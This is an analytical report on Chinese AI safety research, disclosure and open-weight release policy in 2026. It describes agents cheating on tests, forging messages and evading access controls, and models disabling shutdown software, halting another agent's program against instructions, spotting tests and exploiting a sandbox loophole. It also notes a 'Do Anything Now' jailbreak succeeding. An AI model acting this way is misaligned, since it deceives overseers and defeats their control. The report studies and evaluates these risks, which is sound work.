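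These measures remove opportunities to cheat without necessarily making the agent less willing to cheat. An agent that never finds a leftover answer gets no reward for searching, so the tendency to search may weaken over time. But it may also persist and reappear in a customer's system with fewer restrictions. Network limits also have gaps, because a task may require access to a software library that may contain a finished solution.

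Huang and colleagues write that the controls solve only part of the problem and that checking an agent's final result cannot reliably show how the agent reached it. Their experiments measure speed, memory and storage. They do not publish how often agents cheated before and after the changes, so nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how well the controls work.

Tests of finished models provide only indirect evidence of what the sandboxes contributed. Concordia AI still found a mild tendency towards reward hacking in DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports stronger safety controls than in earlier versions, but also that the model could exploit gaps in monitoring.

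DeepSeek can repair its own environments, but Chinese laboratories also get practice tasks from outside suppliers. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) call many of these tasks unreliable. They report that the stored code history gave away answers in two thirds of the environments that the phone maker Xiaomi released with a recent model. They estimate that each of the main Chinese AI companies has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm, because managers want senior researchers to work on capabilities and consider delays too expensive.

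CMLKevin and Sun want to sell or fund a solution to this problem, so they have a reason to emphasise it, and their staff figure is a guess based on conversations. The figure is still a useful contrast with the number of papers. A university group can show that reward hacking exists, but only people inside a company can fix the environments during training.

### From cheating to deception

An agent that reads a log it was not supposed to read is cheating, and if it hides this from the people who check its work, it is also deceiving them. AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) describes a case in which agents built on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their capabilities.

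*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), a long survey led by Peking University, is an attempt to organize such cases. Yang Yaodong, a professor there, worked on both this survey and the paper on elasticity. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, and another member of the organization also contributed.

The survey defines AI deception as a system causing false beliefs to get an outcome that benefits itself. The idea comes from research on animals. Biologists can say that a harmless fly with a wasp's stripes deceives birds without asking what the fly intends. Similarly, researchers can study a model's deception without deciding whether the model has intentions or is conscious.

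The definition separates deception from error. A chatbot that invents a book title causes a false belief but usually gains nothing by it, whereas an agent that reports a failed task as finished gains a reward. Some cases remain hard to classify because "benefit" is vague when applied to a machine. If a developer rewards a chatbot for pleasing users, its false flattery would count as deception, although many people would just call the chatbot badly trained.

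The survey then sorts the causes into three groups. DeepSeek's agents, which Huang and colleagues described almost a year later, provide an example of each.

| Cause | What belongs to it | Example from DeepSeek's training |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Deceptive patterns in the training data, faulty rewards, goals that differ from the intended ones | The checker rewards a passed test however the agent passed it |
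| Capability | Perceiving the situation, planning, and carrying out the plan | The agent understands the operating system well enough to forge a message |
| Trigger | Gaps in supervision, unfamiliar situations, pressure | A communication channel is open and nobody is watching it |

Separating the causes is useful because each needs a different remedy. Better rewards reduce the incentive, and closer supervision removes triggers. Developers are least willing to reduce capability, because they are trying to build agents that plan well. DeepSeek's access controls act almost entirely on the triggers.

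The survey goes too far in claiming that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when something triggers them. In experiments, models typically deceive only some of the time, and how often depends on the wording and the setting. If every case without deception is put down to a weak incentive, no experiment could prove the claim wrong. The three causes work better as a checklist for finding risks than as a law that predicts behaviour.

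### Systems smarter than their supervisors

AI systems become much harder to supervise if they surpass the people who check them. OpenAI popularised the term *superalignment* for this problem in 2023, and by April 2025 papers on it were prominent enough in China to make a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance published a superalignment proposal with colleagues that month.

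OpenAI had experimented with letting a weaker model supervise a stronger one, in the hope that the stronger model would understand what its supervisor meant and do even better. Zeng and colleagues doubt that this can work for superintelligence, because a supervisor that cannot understand an answer cannot judge it. They propose to combine two approaches:

- **External oversight.** People keep the final decision. Automated systems evaluate and correct the AI, in ways people can interpret.
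- **Intrinsic alignment.** The AI develops self-awareness, empathy and an understanding of other minds, so that it infers what people want and cares about their well-being without an instruction.

They call the result *co-alignment*, because they expect humans and AI to adapt to each other and to develop shared values over time.

The external part is close to what others already recommend, while the intrinsic part is more original and much more speculative. Zeng's group has tested the intrinsic part mainly with simple agents in small simulated worlds, using mechanisms modelled on the brain. Agents with something like empathy gave up part of their own reward to help another agent. This shows that researchers can build a mechanism that produces helpful behaviour in a setting they designed. It is very weak evidence of how a superintelligent system would behave, because such a system would have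 far more options and could understand why its designers wanted it to be helpful.

The proposal also conflicts with other Chinese work on self-awareness, which Zeng and colleagues treat as part of the solution. CAICT lists self-awareness among its frontier risks, and TC260 has described it as a step towards AI seizing control. The survey on deception suggests another reason for caution, since a system that understands what people think and feel can use that understanding to deceive them as well as to help them. Empathy is supposed to give the system a reason to use this understanding well, but that part of the proposal has the least evidence.

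Co-alignment also raises a political question. If AI systems help shape the values they will later follow, somebody has to decide which changes people should accept. Letting humans make the final decision answers this question only as long as their own judgment does not come to depend on the systems.

### The Fudan results on self-replication

In December 2024, researchers linked to Fudan University reported that AI systems built on two open-weight models had copied themselves without human help. In 2025 they reported the same for more systems. The finding got a lot of attention because self-replication is one of the red lines of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

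The dispute is about what the finding means. Critics point out that the researchers asked the systems to copy themselves and gave them a suitable environment. Copying files is also routine for a computer. An AI that spread against people's wishes would need to find machines to run on, pay for them or steal access, and stay hidden. The researchers' defenders reply that a warning is only useful before AI can do all of this, and that each new generation of models needs less help.

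Both sides can be right, because the results show that models can replicate themselves under favourable conditions, but not that a model would do so uninvited or survive for long afterwards. Tests elsewhere support this narrower reading. The Shanghai AI Laboratory gave most models a green rating for self-replication in 2025, and Concordia AI found the ability limited in DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. In the newsletter's late 2025 issue, Concordia AI mentions a Chinese paper that tries to quantify the risk instead of testing only whether replication is possible.

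In autumn 2026 the Fudan-linked researchers measured components of loss of control separately in five open-weight models, which makes it easier to see which obstacles remain. But it is disputed whether results on the components can be used to infer loss of control as a whole. A model that does well on separate tests may still fail when it has to combine these abilities over days while people try to stop it.

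### Whose questions are these?

Critics often say that Chinese safety researchers mostly follow agendas from abroad, and the researchers' vocabulary supports this. OpenAI popularised the term "superalignment", Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, and Huang and colleagues cite two foreign papers when they introduce reward hacking. Jeffrey Ding has pointed out in ChinAI how closely Chinese scholars and policymakers follow foreign work, giving CAICT's use of a European paper as an example.

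Figures on AI research in general are consistent with this. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) describes an index in which mainland China's research is the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covers a wider range. Universities and public institutes are central to Chinese research, and their staff need to publish, which is easier on subjects that reviewers already consider important. However, the index does not cover safety separately, and a popular topic can originate in China.

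The shortage of interpretability research in China in 2024 is evidence that Chinese groups were not simply copying the American agenda. Interpretability was then one of the main subjects at Anthropic and among American safety researchers, so groups that copied them should have done much more of it. Concordia AI's rules explain part of the gap, because they exclude papers on small models, and many interpretability papers study such models.

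The works differ too much in originality to be judged together. The survey on deception mostly organises other people's findings, many of them from American laboratories. SafeWork-R1 uses training methods that were common worldwide by 2025, but the laboratory devised its own combination of verifiers. Zeng and colleagues took up a question posed by OpenAI but rejected OpenAI's answer. Ji and colleagues studied a weakness that researchers abroad had already noticed, but offered a new explanation that researchers outside China now have to take into account.

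Chinese and foreign laboratories study some of the same safety problems despite political disagreement. In September 2026, according to Lee, China's foreign ministry dismissed an American proposal to slow frontier development as "fearmongering". That month DeepSeek published an account of agents that forge messages and get around access controls. DeepSeek discovered the problem because its agents were damaging its own file systems.

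## What Chinese companies have promised and published

DeepSeek described how its agents cheat, though no Chinese rule required it to. Such openness was still rare among Chinese developers in 2026, although many of them had promised to be open about risk in two voluntary documents from 2024.

### The Seoul commitments and the domestic pledge

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first. Zhipu, now Z.AI, was the only Chinese one, though MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. Signatories promise to:

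- assess the severe risks of a frontier model before and during training, and again before release;
- set thresholds at which such a risk would be intolerable;
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if safeguards can't keep it below those thresholds;
- publish how they do this, unless it would increase the risk or give away sensitive commercial information.

They also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The exception for commercial information is broad, but outsiders could easily check the central promise by seeing whether a company had published a framework with thresholds by then.

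The AI Industry Alliance, which has close ties to CAICT, organised the domestic pledge that followed in December 2024. The 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. The pledge has six parts: a safety team and risk management, model testing, data security, secure infrastructure, transparency, and frontier safety research.

| | Seoul commitments | Domestic pledge |
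|---|---|---|
| Chinese signatories | One at first, three later | 17 |
| Testing before release | Yes | Yes |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | Yes | No |
| Promise to stop if safeguards fail | Yes | No |
| Deadline for publishing a framework | February 2025 | None |

Some of the companies that signed the pledge had never signed anything similar. It is also much easier to keep. A company could set up a team, test a model, find that the model helps people make pathogens, and release it anyway without breaking any of the six promises.

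Nobody is responsible for checking whether companies comply with either document. None of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul text had fulfilled it by July 2025, five months after the deadline. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), CnAISDA does not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently. CAICT's tests are voluntary, and most of the results are anonymous. Customers therefore can't compare a company's promises with its model's test results.

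### Results for 31 models out of 857

The best measure of what companies actually publish comes from the California research firm SemiAnalysis. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and looked for published results of safety tests that it could match to a specific model. China Economic Review gives the main counts, from which the two middle rows follow by subtraction:

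| What the developer had published | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Results for that model, but not by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no results for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

Thorbecke describes the 3.6 percent in the first two rows as releases "accompanied by a published safety report". This overstates what the companies published, because most of the results were not available at launch and a single test result would have been enough to count.

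A 2025 report by Alibaba covered the company's alignment measures, red-teaming and tools for screening content, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. Such a report can describe good practices, but it gives customers little information about a particular model. A hospital choosing between two Alibaba models, for example, would still not know which gives dangerous advice less often.

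The 3.6 percent share may make the leading models look worse than they are. With about 95 releases per company, the sample must include many small models and variants, and it is sensible for a developer to test only its flagship thoroughly. The count also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests. A count limited to each company's strongest model since 2025, with American companies included for comparison, would be more informative. But the sample's makeup and start date do not explain why only nine models had results by launch, when customers decide whether to use them.

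### Tencent's system card

Several companies began to publish more in the weeks after SemiAnalysis's count. Tencent launched its model Hy4 on 4 November 2026 and then published an 81-page system card, a report on the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. The card included independent third-party evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company.

In its launch announcement, Tencent (2026) said it would release the weights and system cards "in the coming days". Launching the service first makes some sense for an open-weight model, because the company can still restrict or withdraw its own service but can't take back released weights. Outsiders need the system cards before the weights come out, with enough time to object. If both come out on the same day, the company has already made its decision by the time outsiders can read the cards.

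Tencent also reduced the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make misuse harder (Chang, 2026, *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*). This protection stays with every downloaded copy, though it may also make Hy4 less useful to people who defend networks. Moonshot likewise reduced the hacking capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro that autumn, and Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.

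ByteDance's new safety department, which Concordia AI reported in mid-October, is harder to judge. A department can bring together the staff and computing power that safety work needs, but its value to the public depends on whether it can delay a launch and whether it publishes its findings.

### Could DeepSeek's model escape control?

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test, among other things, whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Concordia found, roughly, that the model sometimes resists control but lacks the abilities needed to escape it for long.

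Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of a related model, V4.1 Flash, in October 2026. It received no money, free computing power or special access from DeepSeek. According to AsiaOne, when the model was warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. The figure fell to 2 percent when testers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown.

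Concordia AI's figure without guardrails was 40 percent. The two groups used different models and tests, so the similarity may be partly chance. But resistance to shutdown appeared in both the test DeepSeek paid for and the one it didn't, which makes it less likely that either group simply produced the result its position favoured. Judging by Fangcun's 2 percent, adding a standing instruction that the model must accept being switched off may also be an easy improvement.

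Such an instruction alone would not be enough. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, even though testers had told it not to interfere. Fangcun's researchers think the model can disregard caution to finish a job when work stalls. Like Concordia AI, they saw signs that the model recognised when it was being tested.

Fangcun was unpaid and had less reason to please DeepSeek, but it tested the model through the public interface, where an outsider can't switch the provider's guardrails on and off. Concordia AI, which was paid, compared the model with and without them. Neither test's results came out in time to warn customers at launch. Concordia AI's came out in late November, and the name of the model it tested, V4 Pro 0813, suggests a version from 13 August.

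### DeepSeek's own thresholds

On 3 December, about a week after Concordia AI's results, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. The company had not signed the Seoul commitments, but the summary contains much of what they require of signatories. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

For each of these, DeepSeek compares a new model with existing ones. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes three levels:

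| Level | Ability in the area of risk | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Extra analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Evidence of a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and committee approval |

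Before releasing any weights, DeepSeek tests the model without the guardrails of its online service. It approves the online service and the weights separately, as *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains.

The weakness of comparing a model with others is that its level can drop while it remains just as dangerous. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and DeepSeek has a model that scores 65, which makes it at least L2. If a rival then releases an open-weight model that scores 70, DeepSeek's drops to L1 and no longer needs committee approval. DeepSeek's release would then arguably add little risk, since attackers would prefer the rival's model. But standards set this way can weaken for everyone, as with the American frameworks that measure risk against competitors.

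The red lines could prevent this if they stay fixed. DeepSeek refers to red-line categories from version 2.0 of the framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Concordia AI therefore helped write the categories and was also paid to test one of DeepSeek's models, which is a good reason to have a second tester for the most dangerous models.

The company's AI ethics committee, which supervises the policy, has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, policy, model development, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. Such a committee can know the models well, but most of its members probably depend on the company for their jobs, and some of their teams exist to get products to customers. China has required companies working on AI to set up ethics committees since April 2026, so this part of the policy is probably also meant to meet a legal requirement.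 Liu doubts that companies will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with profit.

### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, regularly grades leading developers. Its *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025) puts Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in a second tier with xAI and Meta, well behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All five received grades in the D range and had major gaps in what they disclosed about risk assessment, in their safety frameworks and in governance, such as policies to protect whistleblowers.

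Two American companies, Meta and xAI, did about as badly as the Chinese ones, so nationality alone does not explain the grades. But Meta and xAI later had a stronger reason to improve, because legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and Europe. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits both, along with the top three companies, with publishing fuller frameworks as those deadlines approached. It also criticises these frameworks, some of which lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

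The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, looks at openness more broadly. It gives DeepSeek a zero for disclosing how it acquired its training data, although the company had described the data as public web pages and e-books plus licensed collections. This item has little to do with catastrophic risk, but it shows that a company can write about a subject without giving the details an outside assessor needs.

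All these grades depend heavily on what companies publish. They measure how well the public can judge a developer, so a company with excellent private tests could still rank near the bottom.

### "We test, and the regulator checks"

One of the main answers Chinese companies give their critics is that they handle risks in their own way and that outsiders should not judge them through a Western lens, as industry insiders argue in The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026). SemiAnalysis itself acknowledges that companies may test in private, and they certainly do some testing, because they need test results to file a model with the CAC.

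Private tests can make a model safer, but they don help anyone else decide whether to trust it. A cloud provider that wants to host an open-weight model has to repeat the tests or trust the developer's claims. The argument about a Western lens is weaker for the most severe risks than for political content, because TC260's framework lists loss of control and biological weapons as risks too.

Chinese regulators review models before launch, a review most American models never go through. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a scheme for grading countries, counts approval or filing requirements as one sign that a state can control deployment. The CAC can use its review to keep an unsafe chatbot off the market, which even a well-written system card can't do.

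But the review mainly concerns content, and it works only if models behave the same way afterwards. Research described in The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* casts doubt on that. In the same research, "Do Anything Now", a three-year-old jailbreak that tells a model to ignore its safety training, worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It failed on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, so Chinese developers are able to block it.

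### Why content comes first

Companies respond to what threatens their business, and political content threatens it immediately. A chatbot that gives the wrong answer about Taiwan can fail its filing or lead the authorities to suspend the service. A model that could help someone make a pathogen may never cause visible harm, and if it does, investigators may not be able to trace it to the developer. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes laboratories that treat safety as a compliance obligation, under regulators who concentrate on information security and content.

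A hypothetical company worth 20 billion yuan shows how this affects a budget. Each year it faces a 10 percent chance of a content scandal that would cost it 500 million yuan, an expected loss of 50 million. It also faces a 0.1 percent chance that its model contributes to a disaster that does 200 billion yuan of damage. The expected damage to society is 200 million, four times the expected cost of the scandal, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only 20 million. If it follows its own interest, it will spend more on content filters than on preventing such a disaster. American companies have the same limit on their losses, but they face much less risk from political content.

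Publishing test results can hurt a company, because a developer that reports, say, a 40 percent failure rate gets bad headlines while a competitor that never ran the test gets none. DIGITIMES wrote in September 2025 that Chinese companies tend to avoid publicising risks because a model seen as dangerous has trouble with both regulators and investors. Competition adds to the pressure, as China has nearly 1,000 large language models (Thorbecke 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

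Some in the industry doubt that their models are advanced enough to pose the dangers Americans worry about. That position is becoming harder to defend, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its sandbox during a cybersecurity test and DeepSeek's agents have damaged the company's own systems. Developers have a reason to fix faults that cost them money, even if they aren't concerned about the public.

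Foreign law may be another reason for the new openness. DeepSeek's four risks closely match the four that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to treat as "systemic," a term from the EU's AI Act. A company that wants customers in Europe has a commercial reason to have such a policy, though the resemblance doesn't prove that DeepSeek wrote its own with EU regulators in mind. Chinese officials could create a similar incentive by requiring developers to submit the results of frontier risk tests when they file a model.

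## Releasing open-weight models safely

A company that finds a dangerous fault in its online service can fix it for every user at once or shut the service down, but it can do neither for a model whose weights it has published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. A developer that is unsure about a model therefore has good reason to wait.

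Users can also remove a published model's safeguards quickly and easily, according to research from May 2026 cited by Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. Flaws are hard to fix after release because a corrected version reaches only the people who install it. Z.AI's model card for *GLM-5.3* on the sharing site Hugging Face shows 410,074 downloads in one month, 37 compressed versions and three that other people have trained further. If Z.AI fixed a flaw, the maker of each of those 40 versions would have to adopt the fix.

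Even mandatory rules may not reach downloaded copies of a model. Chinese services have to label what their models produce, but someone running an open-weight model on their own machine can leave the labels out.

### The case for release

The best argument for open weights comes from people who defend computer systems. In July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, guardrails stopped leading American models from helping with the investigation. Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 instead, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. A filter can easily mistake a defender studying an attack for an attacker. Z.AI also says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel.

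Outsiders can examine an open model much more closely than a closed one. They can check the developer's claims, study what happens inside the model, and attack it with the same tools criminals would use. They usually can't repeat the training, because most developers publish the weights without the data.

Open models are often cheaper as well. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) puts the running costs of GLM-5.2 at roughly half those of comparable American models. Open models also make users less dependent on foreign suppliers. A hospital can run the model and keep its patients' records on its own computers. It can keep using the model if a foreign company or government cuts off access, though it would still depend on the developer for the next version.

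*Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, although Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells access to closed ones. The dispute is about the strongest models, which have become hard to distinguish from the rest. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British estimate from July that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

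### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI

Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI and Z.AI, published their framework in November 2026. It adapts version 2.0 of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework to open weights and covers only models that approach or match the frontier in a dangerous field. It has six steps:

| Step | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Identification | Lists the kinds of misuse and accident that open release makes worse |
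| Thresholds | Sets the warning lines lower than for a hosted model |
| Analysis | Tests what the model can do once someone has tampered with it |
| Evaluation | Places the model in a green, yellow or red zone |
| Mitigation | Concentrates on protection that survives a download |
| Governance | Shares out duties among developers, hosting sites and people who adapt the model |

The thresholds use the Shanghai framework's three factors: deployment environment, threat source and capability. Tse and colleagues add a fourth, societal resilience, which is how well society can withstand and recover from the harm. A model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be unacceptable one year and acceptable the next, after hospitals have repaired their software. This is sensible, but Tse and colleagues give no numbers and ask for an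 overall judgment, which leaves developers a lot of freedom.

They explain in their analysis of threat sources why the lines should be lower for open weights. Most users can't retrain a huge model, but a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. A developer therefore has to plan for what the most skilled user could do, even if nearly all users are harmless.

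Before release, testers should retrain the model on harmful examples, edit its weights and try to get the most dangerous performance out of it. Auditors need full access to the weights for this. The developer should then compare the results with what people can already get from other models, because the new release adds only the difference, called the *marginal risk*. The developer should test again whenever the training data, the tools or the form of release changes.

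Few safeguards on open-weight models withstand changes made by users. Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable, though it doesn't stop a user from supplying the material later. Methods that make a trained model "forget" dangerous knowledge are less durable. In one case, further training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid their effect. Users can leave out the filters around a model, but these still prevent some accidents. Encryption that would allow only authorised people to run or change a model has not yet worked at the scale of frontier models.

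In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, it can release them in stages, give them only to approved researchers, or offer the model online while it decides. In the red zone, it suspends the release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its release, only measures elsewhere can help, such as building better defences or removing dangerous copies from hosting sites.

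Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is open to question, because an AI agent that tried to spread could download its own open weights instead of stealing them, and the developer could not stop it by closing a service. The evidence may be thin because nobody has yet seen such a case outside a laboratory.

The framework also has a conflict of interest. Z.AI helped write it, and it uses Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice.

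### One invented model

Suppose a company wants to publish a large model that is good at programming. It is most worried about criminals attacking hospitals.

The company uses a test with 100 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw. For a hosted model, it would set the yellow line at 60 solved tasks. For open weights, it lowers the line to 45, because it can't monitor users and many hospitals are slow to repair their systems. The red line is 75 solved tasks.

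| What the company tests | Tasks solved | If hosted (line at 60) | If open (line at 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished model, with its refusals | 10 | Green | Green |
| The same model after testers remove the refusals | 58 | Green | Yellow |
| A version trained without hacking material, refusals removed | 43 | Green | Green |
| That version with access to hacking manuals | 49 | Green | Yellow |

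A company that tested only the finished model would have seen a score of 10 and published the weights, believing it was safe to do so. Filtering the data helps, but not quite enough, because attackers can look up the missing information. The company therefore chooses a staged release. For six weeks, only software makers and hospital security teams can use the model, and they repair the flaws it finds. A committee then decides whether to release the weights, and the company publishes the decision with all four scores.

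If the repairs have made hospitals safer, the committee could raise the yellow line by five points, to 50, and release the model. But the framework has no method for calculating how many repairs justify that increase, so a company that wants to publish will find it easy to give them too much credit.

A model over the threshold can also add little marginal risk. If a rival's open model already solves 50 tasks after tampering, releasing one that solves 49 adds almost no risk. Tse and colleagues consider both the threshold and marginal risk without ranking them, but warn that small increases add up. If ten companies in turn each publish a model that solves two more tasks than the last, the total rises by 20, although no single release looked important.

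### Three choices in 2026

Z.AI, Moonshot and Alibaba each faced a version of this decision in the second half of 2026.

| Company and model | Choice | Protects against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI, GLM-5.3 | Released the weights two weeks after the launch | Attacks before defenders have had a first look | Everything after the two weeks |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Removed cyberattack material from training | Some of the model's hacking ability, in every copy | Most of that ability, and retraining |
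| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | Kept the weights closed | Tampering and unmonitored copies | Jailbreaks, and faults that outsiders can't find |

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The model had become better at hacking than the company expected, although Axios reports that Z.AI had deliberately trained it to find flaws. According to the *GLM-5.3* card, it used the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the gains came from later training. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in which a model has to exploit a flaw, GLM-5.3 solved 130 with a six-hour limit, up from 39. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293.

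Z.AI gave selected security partners two weeks to test the model before it published the weights on 28 August. That is enough time to find many flaws in widely used software, but maintainers would struggle to repair them all, and users take even longer to install the repairs. Z.AI also announced the release date before the tests were over, which suggests that it expected the tests to improve the release rather than prevent it.

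The licence adds little protection. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence requires a security review only from organisations that have more than $10 billion in yearly revenue and want to offer the model to others as a service. Criminals are unlikely to fall into that group. The size of the model may be a bigger obstacle. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German report, says the model needs at least 217 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has. A well-funded group could still rent the hardware.

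Z.AI probably waited for safety reasons, but it kept the wait short partly for business reasons. It used the launch to promote its own service for scanning software.

**Moonshot** gave up some of its model's ability. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the model's growing hacking skills to security texts in the data used midway through training and to security exercises in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, giving it the source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program.

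A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, while the released version solved 81 percent. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The filtering doubled the share of failed tasks, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing this comparison, since it makes the effect of the filtering look modest.

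It is unclear how long even this reduction will last. The best evidence for filtering comes from models that never saw the dangerous material in pre-training, but Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as Kimi K3 and filtered only the later stages of training. Someone with a good collection of security exercises may be able to restore much of what the filtering removed.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's stated aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that the company places K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Like DeepSeek's levels, this standard can loosen as competitors improve. Moonshot still seems to have been motivated more by safety than by business, because a better hacking score would have helped it sell the model to security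 companies. The draft export controls came out only a week before the launch, too late to have changed the training, though Moonshot may have expected them.

**Alibaba** launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). It kept the most control of the three companies. It can block an abusive customer, fix a fault for everyone, or publish the weights later. But outsiders have to rely on what Alibaba tells them about the model, and customers depend on the company's prices and goodwill.

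Business is the more likely explanation. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) notes that a company that publishes its weights can't charge the people who download them, and training is expensive. At WAIC in July, leaders of Chinese laboratories described Alibaba's more closed approach to certain models as a business decision, according to Graylin and colleagues. That was four months before Qwen4-Max, so safety or government pressure may have played a part since. But Z.AI and Moonshot both named the dangerous ability that worried them, while Thorbecke notes that Alibaba kept its more powerful model closed but mentions no such reason.

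### The draft export controls

The government began to consider limits of its own in the summer. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss foreign access to their most advanced models, and the strictest option was to bar public release. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes a milder option that would let foreigners use the models online but not download the weights.

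The draft of 16 October covers 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft's general rules, and AsiaOne's report on Moonshot describes the part on hacking.

| Case | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| AI that generates or alters malware | Export ban |
| AI tools that find software flaws | Export restrictions |
| Installing a restricted model abroad | Covered |
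| Foreigners using a model through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not covered |
| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Exempt |
| Open-source exports | Simplified licensing |

The draft is much milder than a ban on open weights. The Ministry of Commerce said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and listed preventing misuse as one of its aims. Concordia AI's newsletter headline was "not the end of open weight", while CNAS saw a possible shift away from China's longstanding support for open models.

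Which of them is right depends largely on whether a model's first upload requires a licence. A model that has been on Hugging Face for a month is already public, but a new one is not, so its developer might need a licence to publish it. Little will change if officials grant these licences routinely, but if they examine the strongest models closely, the licence could become China's first real check on the release of weights. The effect also depends on whether a general model like GLM-5.3, which is very good at finding flaws, counts as a tool for finding them.

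Export control is incomplete as a safety measure because it only covers models that leave the country. A model that helps people attack a power grid is just as dangerous to China when the attacker is Chinese.

No final list had taken effect by early December. Until one does, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

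### Should the strongest models stay open?

Chinese developers, officials and researchers disagree about releasing open-weight models, as do teams within some companies. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, an article in The Strategist, describes a visit to Moonshot where staff said that the research team favoured open models because of what it could build with them, while the marketing team wanted the higher income from closed ones.

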